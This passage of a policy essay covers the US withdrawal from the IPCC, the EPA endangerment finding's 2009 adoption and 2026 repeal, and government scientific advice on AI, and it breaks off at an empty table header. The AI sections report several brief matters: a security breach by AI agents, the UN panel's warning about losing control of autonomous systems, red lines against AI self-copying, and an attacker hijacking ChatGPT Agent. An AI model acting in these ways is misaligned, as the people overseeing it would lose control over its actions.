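On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, the 1992 climate convention and 64 other international bodies. The White House said many of them promoted radical climate policies and conflicted with American sovereignty. The government had already stopped taking part in the IPCC. It pulled out of the panel's February 2025 session in Hangzhou days before it began, CarbonCopy reported, and Katherine Calvin, the NASA chief scientist who co-chaired the mitigation group, did not attend.

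American scientists can still write IPCC reports, and a group of universities organised nominations when the US government did not. But the government gave up its say over what the panel publishes, although it had pressed in the 1980s for a panel answerable to governments. It did so while its regulators were abandoning rules that relied on IPCC findings.

The dispute over dates began in January 2024 under President Biden, so the withdrawal did not cause it, but the withdrawal did leave the panel with less money. The United States had supplied 30% of all direct contributions since 1988 and gave nothing in the first half of 2025. In those six months the panel received 1.2 million Swiss francs from all contributors and spent 2.9 million.

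### Addis Ababa and the December budget

The October 2026 session in Addis Ababa was the last regular meeting at which governments could agree on reports in time for the stocktake. Delegates narrowed seven proposals to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation | Reports finished before COP33 |
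|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

Russia called the third option ideal. The technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so under any of the four options only the physical science report would be ready in time. The faster options would get the other two reports to ministers before COP33, but too late for the experts doing the preparatory work.

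The meeting ran past its scheduled end on Friday 16 October, and many delegations from small islands and the least developed countries had to leave, according to Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*. The same thing had happened in Hangzhou, where the session ran more than 30 hours over, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*. Both sides say they are defending poorer countries' participation, but their long arguments have repeatedly shut those countries out of the final decisions. This time Jim Skea, the chair, suspended the session. The delegates had not agreed a budget either, which left the panel in what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) calls a "serious funding crisis".

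Governments met online again at the start of December and agreed a budget for 2027 early on the 4th. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* put it at $11.7 million. The IPCC announced that work on all the planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, told *Le Figaro* that the work could continue but "under very difficult conditions", and called the announcement misleading.

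Skea warned in April 2026 that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the dates before the end of 2026. The panel will discuss the timetable again in Singapore in March 2027.

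## Climate science in United States regulation, 2007–2026

In the United States, the Clean Air Act can turn a scientific judgement into a legal duty, whereas no government has to act on an IPCC report. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must limit any air pollutant from new vehicles if its head judges that the pollutant contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". EPA made that judgement about greenhouse gases in its 2009 endangerment finding. It withdrew the finding in February 2026, arguing that the law had never allowed it to make such a judgement about greenhouse gases.

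### Massachusetts v. EPA

In 1999 a group of environmental organisations petitioned EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, saying that the Clean Air Act gave it no power over global warming and that regulation would be unwise anyway, partly because the science was uncertain. It cited a 2001 National Research Council report as evidence of the uncertainty.

Massachusetts and other states took their case against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to the Supreme Court. Eighteen climate scientists, including the ozone chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, filed a brief telling the justices that EPA had misread the National Research Council's report. In April 2007 the Court ruled for the states by five votes to four. It held that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. EPA could decline to regulate them only if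 it found that they did not contribute to climate change, or if it gave a reason based on the Act for not deciding whether they did.

EPA now had to answer a scientific question in public, though the Court left the conclusion to the agency. President George W. Bush's White House delayed the answer. When EPA e-mailed it a draft finding of endangerment in December 2007, officials refused to open the message. In July 2008 the agency asked for public comments instead of issuing a finding, and warned that regulating greenhouse gases under the Act could expand its authority enormously.

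### The finding of 2009

Lisa Jackson, President Obama's EPA administrator, issued the endangerment finding in December 2009. It concluded that six greenhouse gases, including carbon dioxide and methane, endangered health and welfare by changing the climate, and that new American vehicles contributed to the problem. EPA put the vehicles' share at 4.3% of the world's emissions. It admitted that it would usually expect a larger share before regulating a source of local pollution, but argued that every contributor to a global problem had to do its part.

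EPA based its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare mainly on existing assessments by the IPCC, the National Research Council and the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates the government's climate research. EPA did no new climate research for the finding, but its officials could draw on thousands of studies that other scientists had already evaluated.

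After the finding, EPA had to set emission standards. It issued the first in 2010, for cars of model years 2012 to 2016, and later made similar findings for other sources. PBS's *Groups sue Trump's EPA over repeal of rule that supported climate protections* calls the 2009 finding the legal basis of nearly all climate regulation under the Act.

Industry groups and several states challenged EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, arguing in the federal appeals court in Washington that the agency had delegated its judgement to outside bodies. In June 2012 three judges unanimously rejected that argument, writing that EPA did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it faced a scientific question. The challengers also objected that EPA had not submitted the finding to its own Science Advisory Board, but the judges saw no sign that the board's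 review would have changed the result. The Supreme Court declined to review the finding in 2013, although in 2014 and 2022 it struck down EPA rules for power plants and factories that were based on the finding.

The finding survived President Trump's first term too. In 2017 his first EPA administrator, Scott Pruitt, wanted a "red team" of critics to challenge mainstream climate science in public, an idea the physicist Steven Koonin had promoted. The White House stopped the plan.

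### The National Climate Assessment

On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump ordered EPA to report on whether the finding was legal and still applicable. In February, Lee Zeldin, the agency's new administrator, recommended reconsidering the finding.

In April the administration dismissed the nearly 400 volunteers who were writing the sixth National Climate Assessment, the government's main report on how climate change affects the United States. The administration told them it was re-evaluating the report's scope. The Global Change Research Program, which produces the report, had supplied much of the evidence for the 2009 finding. That summer the website with the five earlier editions went offline.

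A 1990 law requires a climate assessment at least every four years but does not protect the authors, so a president can dismiss them and still promise to obey the law with a different report. The American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society invited researchers to publish the work in their journals. This kept the research available, but an agency can ignore a collection of journal articles more easily than the government's own assessment.

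### The Climate Working Group

Energy Secretary Chris Wright had meanwhile chosen five people to write a different account of the science. John Christy and Roy Spencer, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, were known for measuring temperatures from satellites. Judith Curry had led the earth sciences department at Georgia Tech, and Ross McKitrick was a Canadian economist. The fifth was Koonin, who had worked for BP and for Obama's Energy Department. All five had publicly criticised mainstream views of climate change.

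The Climate Working Group had a draft by 27 May and finished its report on 23 July. The group accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet and pointed out that it also helps plants grow. But it argued that many climate models exaggerate the warming, and that American records show no long-term increase in most kinds of extreme weather. It concluded that warming would probably do less economic harm than commonly believed, and that aggressive efforts to prevent it might do more harm than good. It also said that the direct effect of American policies on the global climate would be too small to detect.

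Wright wrote in a foreword that he had not controlled the group's conclusions. That may well be true, but most of the conclusions were predictable from the five members' earlier work. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) report in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* that e-mails show the department had asked the group to supply EPA with a scientific record for the repeal. On 29 July, six days after the date on the report, Zeldin signed a proposal to rescind the finding. The proposal cited the group's work extensively.

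Officials can reasonably commission critics. Consensus assessments can understate real disagreements, and officials may want to hear the strongest argument against what most experts tell them. But the criticism is useful only if somebody answers it before the decision, and Wright appointed nobody to do that.

### Two replies

The climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised a response from more than 85 experts, who reviewed the working group's report chapter by chapter and submitted over 400 pages of comments on 2 September 2025. They found that the group had misrepresented studies, selected data that suited its case and often used poor statistics or none. Ben Santer, whose IPCC chapter had caused the dispute of 1995, had already told the news agency AFP that the group cited his research but contradicted its findings. Down To Earth's *Trump's plan to wipe out US climate rules*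 notes that the reviewers also thought the evidence of harm had grown since 2009.

The reviewers were volunteers, and many of them already distrusted the report they set out to check, so their selection was not neutral either. Their main advantage was having far more specialists, who could compare each claim with the study it cited.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine examined whether the evidence gathered since 2009 supported EPA's original finding. They began the study without a government request and paid for it themselves. A committee under Shirley Tilghman, a biologist and former president of Princeton, assessed the research on climate, health and welfare in the United States, and outside experts reviewed its draft. The 135-page report appeared on 17 September, five days before EPA stopped accepting comments. The committee concluded that the 2009 finding had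 been accurate and that the evidence for it was now stronger.

The Academies' report was harder for EPA to dismiss than the submission from 85 scientists, because the Clean Air Act requires EPA to explain any important difference between a proposed rule and the Academies' pertinent findings. No similar provision covers scientists who write in on their own initiative.

### The ruling on the working group

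The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued the Energy Department on 12 August, arguing that Wright had set up the group in breach of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Wright disbanded the group in September.

Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme, reports that on 17 September 2025 a federal district judge in Massachusetts rejected the department's claim that the group was exempt from the Act. But he declined to issue a preliminary injunction because the two organisations had not shown that the secrecy was causing them irreparable harm. In December he ordered the department to release the group's records. On 30 January 2026 he declared that the department had violated the Act's rules on open meetings, open records and fair balance.

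The ruling made the report risky for EPA to use. In January the Environmental Defense Fund used the released records when it asked EPA to withdraw its proposal, as Bloomberg Law's *Green Group Moves to Quash Upcoming Endangerment Rule* (2026) describes. The case did not establish that the group that wrote the report was wrong about the climate. A balanced committee that met in public could have reached the same conclusions, though it would have had more trouble agreeing on them.

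### The repeal of February 2026

Zeldin and Trump announced the final rule on 12 February, and EPA published it six days later. The agency stated in a footnote to *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) that it was not relying on either version of the working group's report "for any aspect of this final action", citing its legal conclusions and commenters' concerns. It also dropped its proposed new finding that the science was too weak. The agency wrote that Zeldin still had doubts about the science, but that the repeal "is a matter of statutory interpretation, not scientific analysis".

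EPA gave three main legal reasons for this interpretation. First, it argued that "air pollution" in the 1970 Act means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, such as smog, and not a change in the global atmosphere. Second, it argued that it must consider the danger and the standards together, rather than declare a danger in one document and work out the standards later. Third, it argued that the emissions it regulates must themselves contribute to the danger it identifies, so it cannot point to harm from global emissions and then regulate a small American share of them.

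EPA also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court had used it in 2022 to reject a plan to move power stations away from fossil fuels.

The last argument was that regulating vehicles would be futile. EPA estimated what would happen if every vehicle in the United States, old and new, stopped emitting greenhouse gases. It then halved the result to approximate the standards it had adopted in 2024:

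| Change in American vehicle emissions | Warming avoided by 2050 | Warming avoided by 2100 | Sea level rise avoided by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete elimination | 0.013°C | 0.037°C | 1.4 cm |
| Half of that | 0.007°C | 0.019°C | 0.7 cm |

EPA pointed out that the measured global temperature had varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025, almost four times the largest figure in the table. It said the effects were too small to matter and that standards costing trillions of dollars were unreasonable.

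The comparison is misleading because natural swings from year to year largely cancel out, while the extra warming from emissions persists. The argument also depends on how finely one divides emissions into sources. If 50 sources each added 0.037°C, together they would warm the planet by 1.85°C, yet regulating any one of them would be futile by EPA's reasoning. EPA's better answer is that American law cannot bind the other 49. Whether the United States should act anyway, in the hope that others will too, is a question of policy rather than science.

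The rule ended all greenhouse gas standards for road vehicles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act*, manufacturers no longer have to measure or report these emissions, even for older models. In September 2026 EPA also repealed its greenhouse gas standards for power plants.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters of the repeal have a serious argument that Congress, rather than EPA, should decide whether to regulate greenhouse gases. Congress wrote the vehicle provision decades before climate change became a major political issue, and EPA warned in 2008 that using it for greenhouse gases would affect nearly every household. In 2024, in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws. EPA had relied on ambiguity in 2009, including when it decided how large a share of emissions counted as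 a contribution. In *Making Sense of the EPA Endangerment Finding Rule*, Roger Pielke Jr., one of the two authors who interviewed the presidents' science advisers, writes that laws tend to grow less precise with age, and that the 2024 decision leaves it to Congress to keep them precise and up to date.

But *Loper Bright* does not favour the new interpretation over the old one. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, and opponents say the Supreme Court had already largely done so in 2007. EPA replies that the Court interpreted only the term "air pollutant", not "air pollution". That distinction is hard to reconcile with the Court's instruction to EPA to decide whether greenhouse gases contribute to climate change, which would have been pointless if climate change could never count under the Act. Congress had also included effects on climate in the Act's definition of welfare. The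 major questions argument is stronger, because the Court developed most of that doctrine after 2007. None of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court.

Opponents also deny that EPA has left science out. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) argues that the rule still rests on a scientific conclusion, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal* accuses the agency of presenting scientific disputes as statutory ones. The Union is suing EPA and so has an interest in making this charge, but the futility argument supports it, because its figure of 0.037°C comes from a climate model.

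The economic case for the repeal is weak by EPA's own numbers. Trump said it would save $1.3 trillion, but Guillén and Chemnick found nearly $1.5 trillion of costs through 2055 in the agency's analysis, mostly for fuel, repairs, insurance and traffic. That figure excludes damage to health and the climate. The same analysis gave a net saving of $250 billion when it assumed lower fuel prices. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026 by the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, estimates that finalised and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power plant rules would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050 through ordinary air pollution. EPA said it had not relied on its economic analysis for the repeal.

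### The appeal

Seventeen health and environmental groups challenged the repeal on 18 February, the day EPA published it. Eighteen young people filed a separate case the same day, and 24 states and a number of cities and counties followed in March. Another 25 states, led by West Virginia and Kentucky, asked to join the case on EPA's side. So did the American Petroleum Institute and several other industry groups, according to the docket for *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (Martire, 2026). The repeal took effect on 20 April.

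The cases went to the same appeals court that had upheld the finding in 2012, and most of the activity there has been procedural. In April the challengers asked EPA to reconsider the rule. Earthjustice's *Petition for Reconsideration* argues that the futility analysis was entirely new, so the public had no chance to comment on it. The young people asked the court to suspend the repeal while it considered their case, and EPA and industry groups opposed the request.

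On 29 July many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA could act on the petitions. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes their claim that the agency had first based its futility argument on the working group's report, then replaced it with "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". EPA opposed the pause on 10 August. The docket in *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (Climate Litigation Database, 2026), which runs to 11 August, lists no decision on the pause or the suspension. The court had said in April that it would not ask for a briefing timetable until it had dealt with such motions.

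Menton, a lawyer and blogger who supports the repeal, suspects the challengers of delaying in the hope of a Democratic president in 2029. They may well see an advantage in delay, but they also asked for the repeal to be suspended, and they have legitimate reason to complain that the rule's key calculation appeared only in the final version.

### What procedure could protect

The administration first bypassed the established scientific advice by choosing advisers who disagreed with it. When their report became a liability, the administration relied instead on arguments that required no scientific advisers. This second method was more effective because the Academies could show that the working group was wrong about heatwaves, but they had no special authority on what Congress meant by "air pollution" in 1970.

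Neither the working group nor its critics seem to have changed the decision. Trump had ordered the review six months before the group reported, and the proposal of July 2025 already contained the main legal arguments. The critics probably did change the reasons EPA gave. The agency had been ready to declare that the science no longer supported the finding, but chose not to after the Academies' report and the lawsuit.

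Procedural requirements helped the repeal's opponents. EPA had to publish its proposal and accept comments, which put the Academies' report into the official record, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act led to the release of the working group's e-mails. But neither requirement could stop the repeal, and the final judgment on the working group came more than four months after the comment period closed. When commenters objected that EPA had bypassed its Science Advisory Board, the agency used procedural precedent in its own defense, citing the 2012 ruling that had excused the same omission in the original finding.

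Because EPA dropped the scientific argument, the court case could also restrict later administrations. If the courts accept that the Act gives EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, those administrations will need a new law from Congress before they can regulate them, however strong the evidence becomes. A later administration could have cited the Academies and issued a new finding if EPA had repealed the old one because it thought the evidence was weak.

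## Scientists advising governments on AI, 2023–2026

When the Environmental Protection Agency issued its endangerment finding in 2009, its staff could draw on two decades of climate assessments. Governments had nothing comparable on artificial intelligence (AI) when ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. They have since set up scientific panels, testing institutes and advisory councils. Most of these resemble earlier bodies in nuclear or climate policy, but only partly, because companies build the most capable AI systems and employ many of the people who understand them.

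### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

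The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report, which follow the IPCC in barring policy recommendations. But Bengio chose the writers and had the final say on the wording. Each government that attended the summit could nominate a member of an advisory panel, which commented on drafts. A member who still disagreed could have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix, but could not block the text.

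Even so, the report was out of date when it appeared. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, which did far better than its predecessors on difficult tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio had to add a note about it. In the autumn of 2025 his group published two short updates instead of waiting for the next edition.

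It is hard to find a government decision that followed from this work. The best candidate is the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which covers several of the same risks. But Bengio helped lead the drafting of its safety chapter, so he may have influenced the code more as a drafter than through his report.

California is a clearer case of advice on AI changing a law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice. In June 2025 they recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. State senator Scott Wiener then added disclosure and incident reporting to a bill he had already introduced, citing the group's report, and Newsom signed it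 that September. The bill had protected whistleblowers from the start, so that part did not come from the advice. Newsom also had a political reason to sign something after his veto, but the academics seem to have determined much of what he signed.

### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members write one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and shorter briefs when they think them necessary. They may not prescribe policy or cover military uses of AI, the subject closest to the nuclear precedents.

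More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The secretary-general recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any country. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members include two Americans, despite the US vote, and two Chinese scientists. They elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Because Bengio leads both assessments, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

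In a preliminary report published on 1 July, after first meeting on 3 March, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI capabilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, and that nobody had a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. In a September brief, the panel concluded from a recent security breach by AI agents that stopping one such incident did not show that people could control more capable systems (summarised in United Nations, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, 2026).

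Members present their findings to an annual UN conference that cannot make rules, so the findings can affect policy only through national governments. After five months, there is no clear example of this happening.

### Whether governments should approve the text

The three assessment bodies differ most in who controls the wording of their reports.

| Body | Who chooses the authors | Who has the last word | Time between main reports |
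|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A bureau of elected scientists, mostly from government nominations | Governments, line by line, for the summary | 5 to 8 years |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | The chair | About a year |
| UN panel on AI | The secretary-general and the General Assembly | The panel | A year |

According to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries negotiating the panel wanted governments to give it some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had represented the developing countries in those talks.

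Supporters of government approval argue that a government cannot easily disown a finding it has accepted, and that its officials learn the science by arguing over it. This matters for AI because the United States, which has most of the leading developers, voted against the UN panel and can now easily ignore it. But approval gives less protection than its supporters hope, since the United States left the IPCC even though its delegates had accepted IPCC summaries for decades.

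The case against requiring government delegates to approve the text is stronger for AI than for climate change. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the effects of AI are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled with national strategic interests. Delegates would therefore have more reason to delete politically awkward sentences, and could more easily cite uncertainty as the justification. Approval would also take too long for an annual report. The UN panel completed its preliminary report in only four months, partly because delegates did not have to agree to it.

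One compromise would let governments comment on a report but not delete anything from it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended that an advisory council review the panel's annual report and add footnotes where its members disagreed. Readers would then know which governments rejected which findings. The General Assembly did not adopt the idea.

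Some critics doubt that the UN panel is as independent as it appears. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues wrote in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it was unclear whether governments might filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries. The panel's statement that it had "full discretion" over the contents largely answers this, and the UN says it does not review or approve the findings. Governments can still influence the panel less directly, because they appoint its members, pay for much of its work and can decide in 2027 whether it should continue.

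Tucker and colleagues had a better argument, that the panel should report scientific disagreement more clearly. The panel's task includes recording where scientists disagree, but its report presents a "broad consensus" and adds only that no member need endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to adopt something like the IPCC's calibrated terms, such as "likely", and to print competing views side by side.

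Wording that seems neutral can also favour one side. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared the panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The UN panel described systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning who sets their objectives. Salvaggio fears that laws based on the panel's definition will leave out developers' responsibility. He may be reading too much into one paragraph, since the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions.

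### Technical staff inside government

Britain and the United States each announced an institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both depend on companies' willingness to let them examine models before release.

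The evidence of practical effect is strongest for these institutes, but it mostly concerns their effect on companies. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found a way for an attacker to take over ChatGPT Agent, and that the company had fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said that the British institute had found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said that findings from the two institutes had led it to redesign some of its safeguards. These accounts come from the companies, which benefit from appearing responsive, but the claims are specific and the timing is clear. Government decisions are harder to trace to the institutes, partly because ministers and officials can receive sensitive test results in private.

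The American centre's director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

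In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two former officials who said that people at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

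Critics of the new arrangement fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Eisenhower's science committee lends the second view some support, since its influence in 1958 came from its access to him. But its members had university posts to return to, whereas CAISSI's staff work for the government full-time. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot compare its findings with what the White House decides.

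### The president's council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is the nearest successor to Eisenhower's committee. According to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), its purpose is to advise on strengthening American leadership in science and technology. President Trump re-established it in January 2025 but did not appoint anyone until March 2026, when the White House announced the appointments in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026).

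Most of his first appointees run, founded or finance technology companies. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI models. John Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, is one of the few who spent much of their careers at a university, and he has also co-founded a company.

Most of Eisenhower's advisers had little to lose from the cuts they recommended, but several of Trump's could lose a great deal if the government restricted AI. These industry advisers also know things professors do not, such as what their companies plan to build and what it will cost. A president who wants to speed up the industry can reasonably consult the people who run it, but their stake in it makes it hard for them to tell him that it should slow down.

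In October 2026 Trump set up a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the council. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The last could lead to rules for council members' own companies. The task force has 120 days to do its work, until about the middle of February 2027.

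On 3 December the task force's chairs agreed with company leaders on deadlines for four goals of a non-binding safety accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is for the companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The task force had asked for the council's report only seven weeks earlier, so the report is unlikely to have influenced these deadlines. No other decision on AI clearly follows from the council's advice so far.

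### Meetings of scientists from rival states

The International Dialogues on AI Safety follow the example of the Pugwash conferences. Since October 2023 they have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants proposed several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September they called for research on how countries could verify one another's promises about AI.

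In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments could easily have reached this agreement without the dialogues, because the red lines did not deal with nuclear command and the United States had already adopted the rule for its own forces in 2022. The timing does allow for some influence, since the Beijing meeting took place eight months before the agreement.

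There is no evidence that the AI dialogues have affected official talks the way the Pugwash proposal for sealed seismic stations did in 1962. The dialogues may still have made scientists in each country more familiar with the other's concerns, but the published statements cannot show whether that changed any official's mind.

### What reviews of the nuclear analogy conclude

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works widely acknowledge that the two technologies differ. Private companies lead the development of AI, progress is unusually fast, and software is harder to monitor than uranium. Experts also agree less about the dangers of AI than governments did about the bomb after Hiroshima.

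Hatz concludes that the analogy is still useful because most authors do not want to copy nuclear institutions. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence. Others look for mistakes to avoid. In 1946, for instance, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and several authors expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that seems to have the same aim. A third group, often citing Niels Bohr's appeals to Roosevelt and Churchill, uses the history to show that governments have at least considered very ambitious schemes.

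The works Hatz reviewed are more cautious about the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and is the most popular model for an AI inspectorate. Most of those that discuss it stress that the agency has trouble enforcing its rules and that software is hard to track. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) illustrates the tracking problem with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement can yet show that an AI system is harmless. Hatz also cites a more hopeful study, which argues that inspectors could check computer chips instead, because chips are physical objects and relatively few companies make the advanced ones.

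These reviews are mainly about treaties and regulators. For scientific advisers, four differences matter more.

A nuclear adviser with a security clearance could see most of the facts that officials saw, but a clearance gives no access to an AI company's unpublished test results. A government needs the company's consent or a law to obtain them. Cryptography is a closer parallel because a company, IBM, designed the 1977 encryption standard, but outsiders could examine the published cipher and calculate the cost of breaking it. Outsiders can test an AI model only once it is on sale, and they seldom know how the company trained it. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel criticised developers for assessing their own systems and then relied heavily on developers' evidence.

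The European Union has tried to solve this problem through its AI Act, which lets a scientific panel issue an alert about a model by simple majority. The alert allows the European Commission to demand documents from the developer and test the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. This is the closest AI policy has come to the American Clean Air Act, but the Commission can decline to act on an alert, whereas EPA had to regulate after an endangerment finding.

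Four of the 40 members of the UN panel work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. All members must disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the panel's report. Under the European Union's stricter rules (2025), the experts on its panel should be independent of any AI provider.

Scientific advisers had conflicts of interest before AI, including on the National Academy's pesticide committee and at the weapons laboratories. But a senior AI researcher may own shares worth millions, whereas a physicist at Livermore stood to gain a bigger budget for the laboratory. Strict rules excluding everyone with a stake would remove much of the expertise from a panel on AI, and more than they would from a panel on climate change.

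It is also unclear whether financial interests favor playing down the risks of AI or emphasizing them. Executives have an obvious reason to play down risks that might bring regulation. Salvaggio argues that warnings of catastrophe also help the companies, because they are free advertising for the power of their products. That may be true of some warnings, but it doesn't affect whether they are correct.

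Experts disagree more about AI than they did about nuclear weapons, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Everybody had seen the danger of the bomb after Hiroshima, while the danger from AI is still mostly a forecast. Physicists were also divided over nuclear weapons, and the IPCC took two decades to become certain that people were warming the planet. Scientists may come to agree about AI too, but any decision in the next few years would have to be made before they do.

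**Change faster than the assessment.** The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. With a doubling time of *d* months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months:

| Time | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
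|---|---|---|
| 4 months (the UN panel's first meeting to its first report) | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 6 years (a typical IPCC cycle) | 1,200 times | 260,000 times |

The last row is too long an extrapolation to be a forecast, but it shows why nobody wants the IPCC's timetable for AI. Even an annual report would describe systems that handled tasks only an eighth to a third as long as those current systems can handle. Earlier advisers faced surprises too, such as the new test data that upset the Geneva experts' plan in 1958. But earthquakes did not change, so each year of research made seismologists' advice more reliable, whereas research on an AI model may be of little help in understanding the model that replaces it.

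Governments make some decisions about AI faster than any assessment can be completed. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, and the suspension ended after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues criticise the order as an act of executive discretion with no statutory process. The UN panel took four months to produce its preliminary report, so it could not have advised on the order in time, but technical staff already inside the government could have if someone had asked them.

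## What separates the cases where advice prevailed from those where it did not

Scientists got at least part of what they asked for in nine of the fifteen cases below. The allies listed are people or organisations that wanted the same result and had some power over the decision. The last column shows how long each outcome lasted, whether or not it matched the advice.

| Case | Channel | In time? | Experts agreed? | What others could check | Powerful allies | Outcome | How long it stood |
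|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
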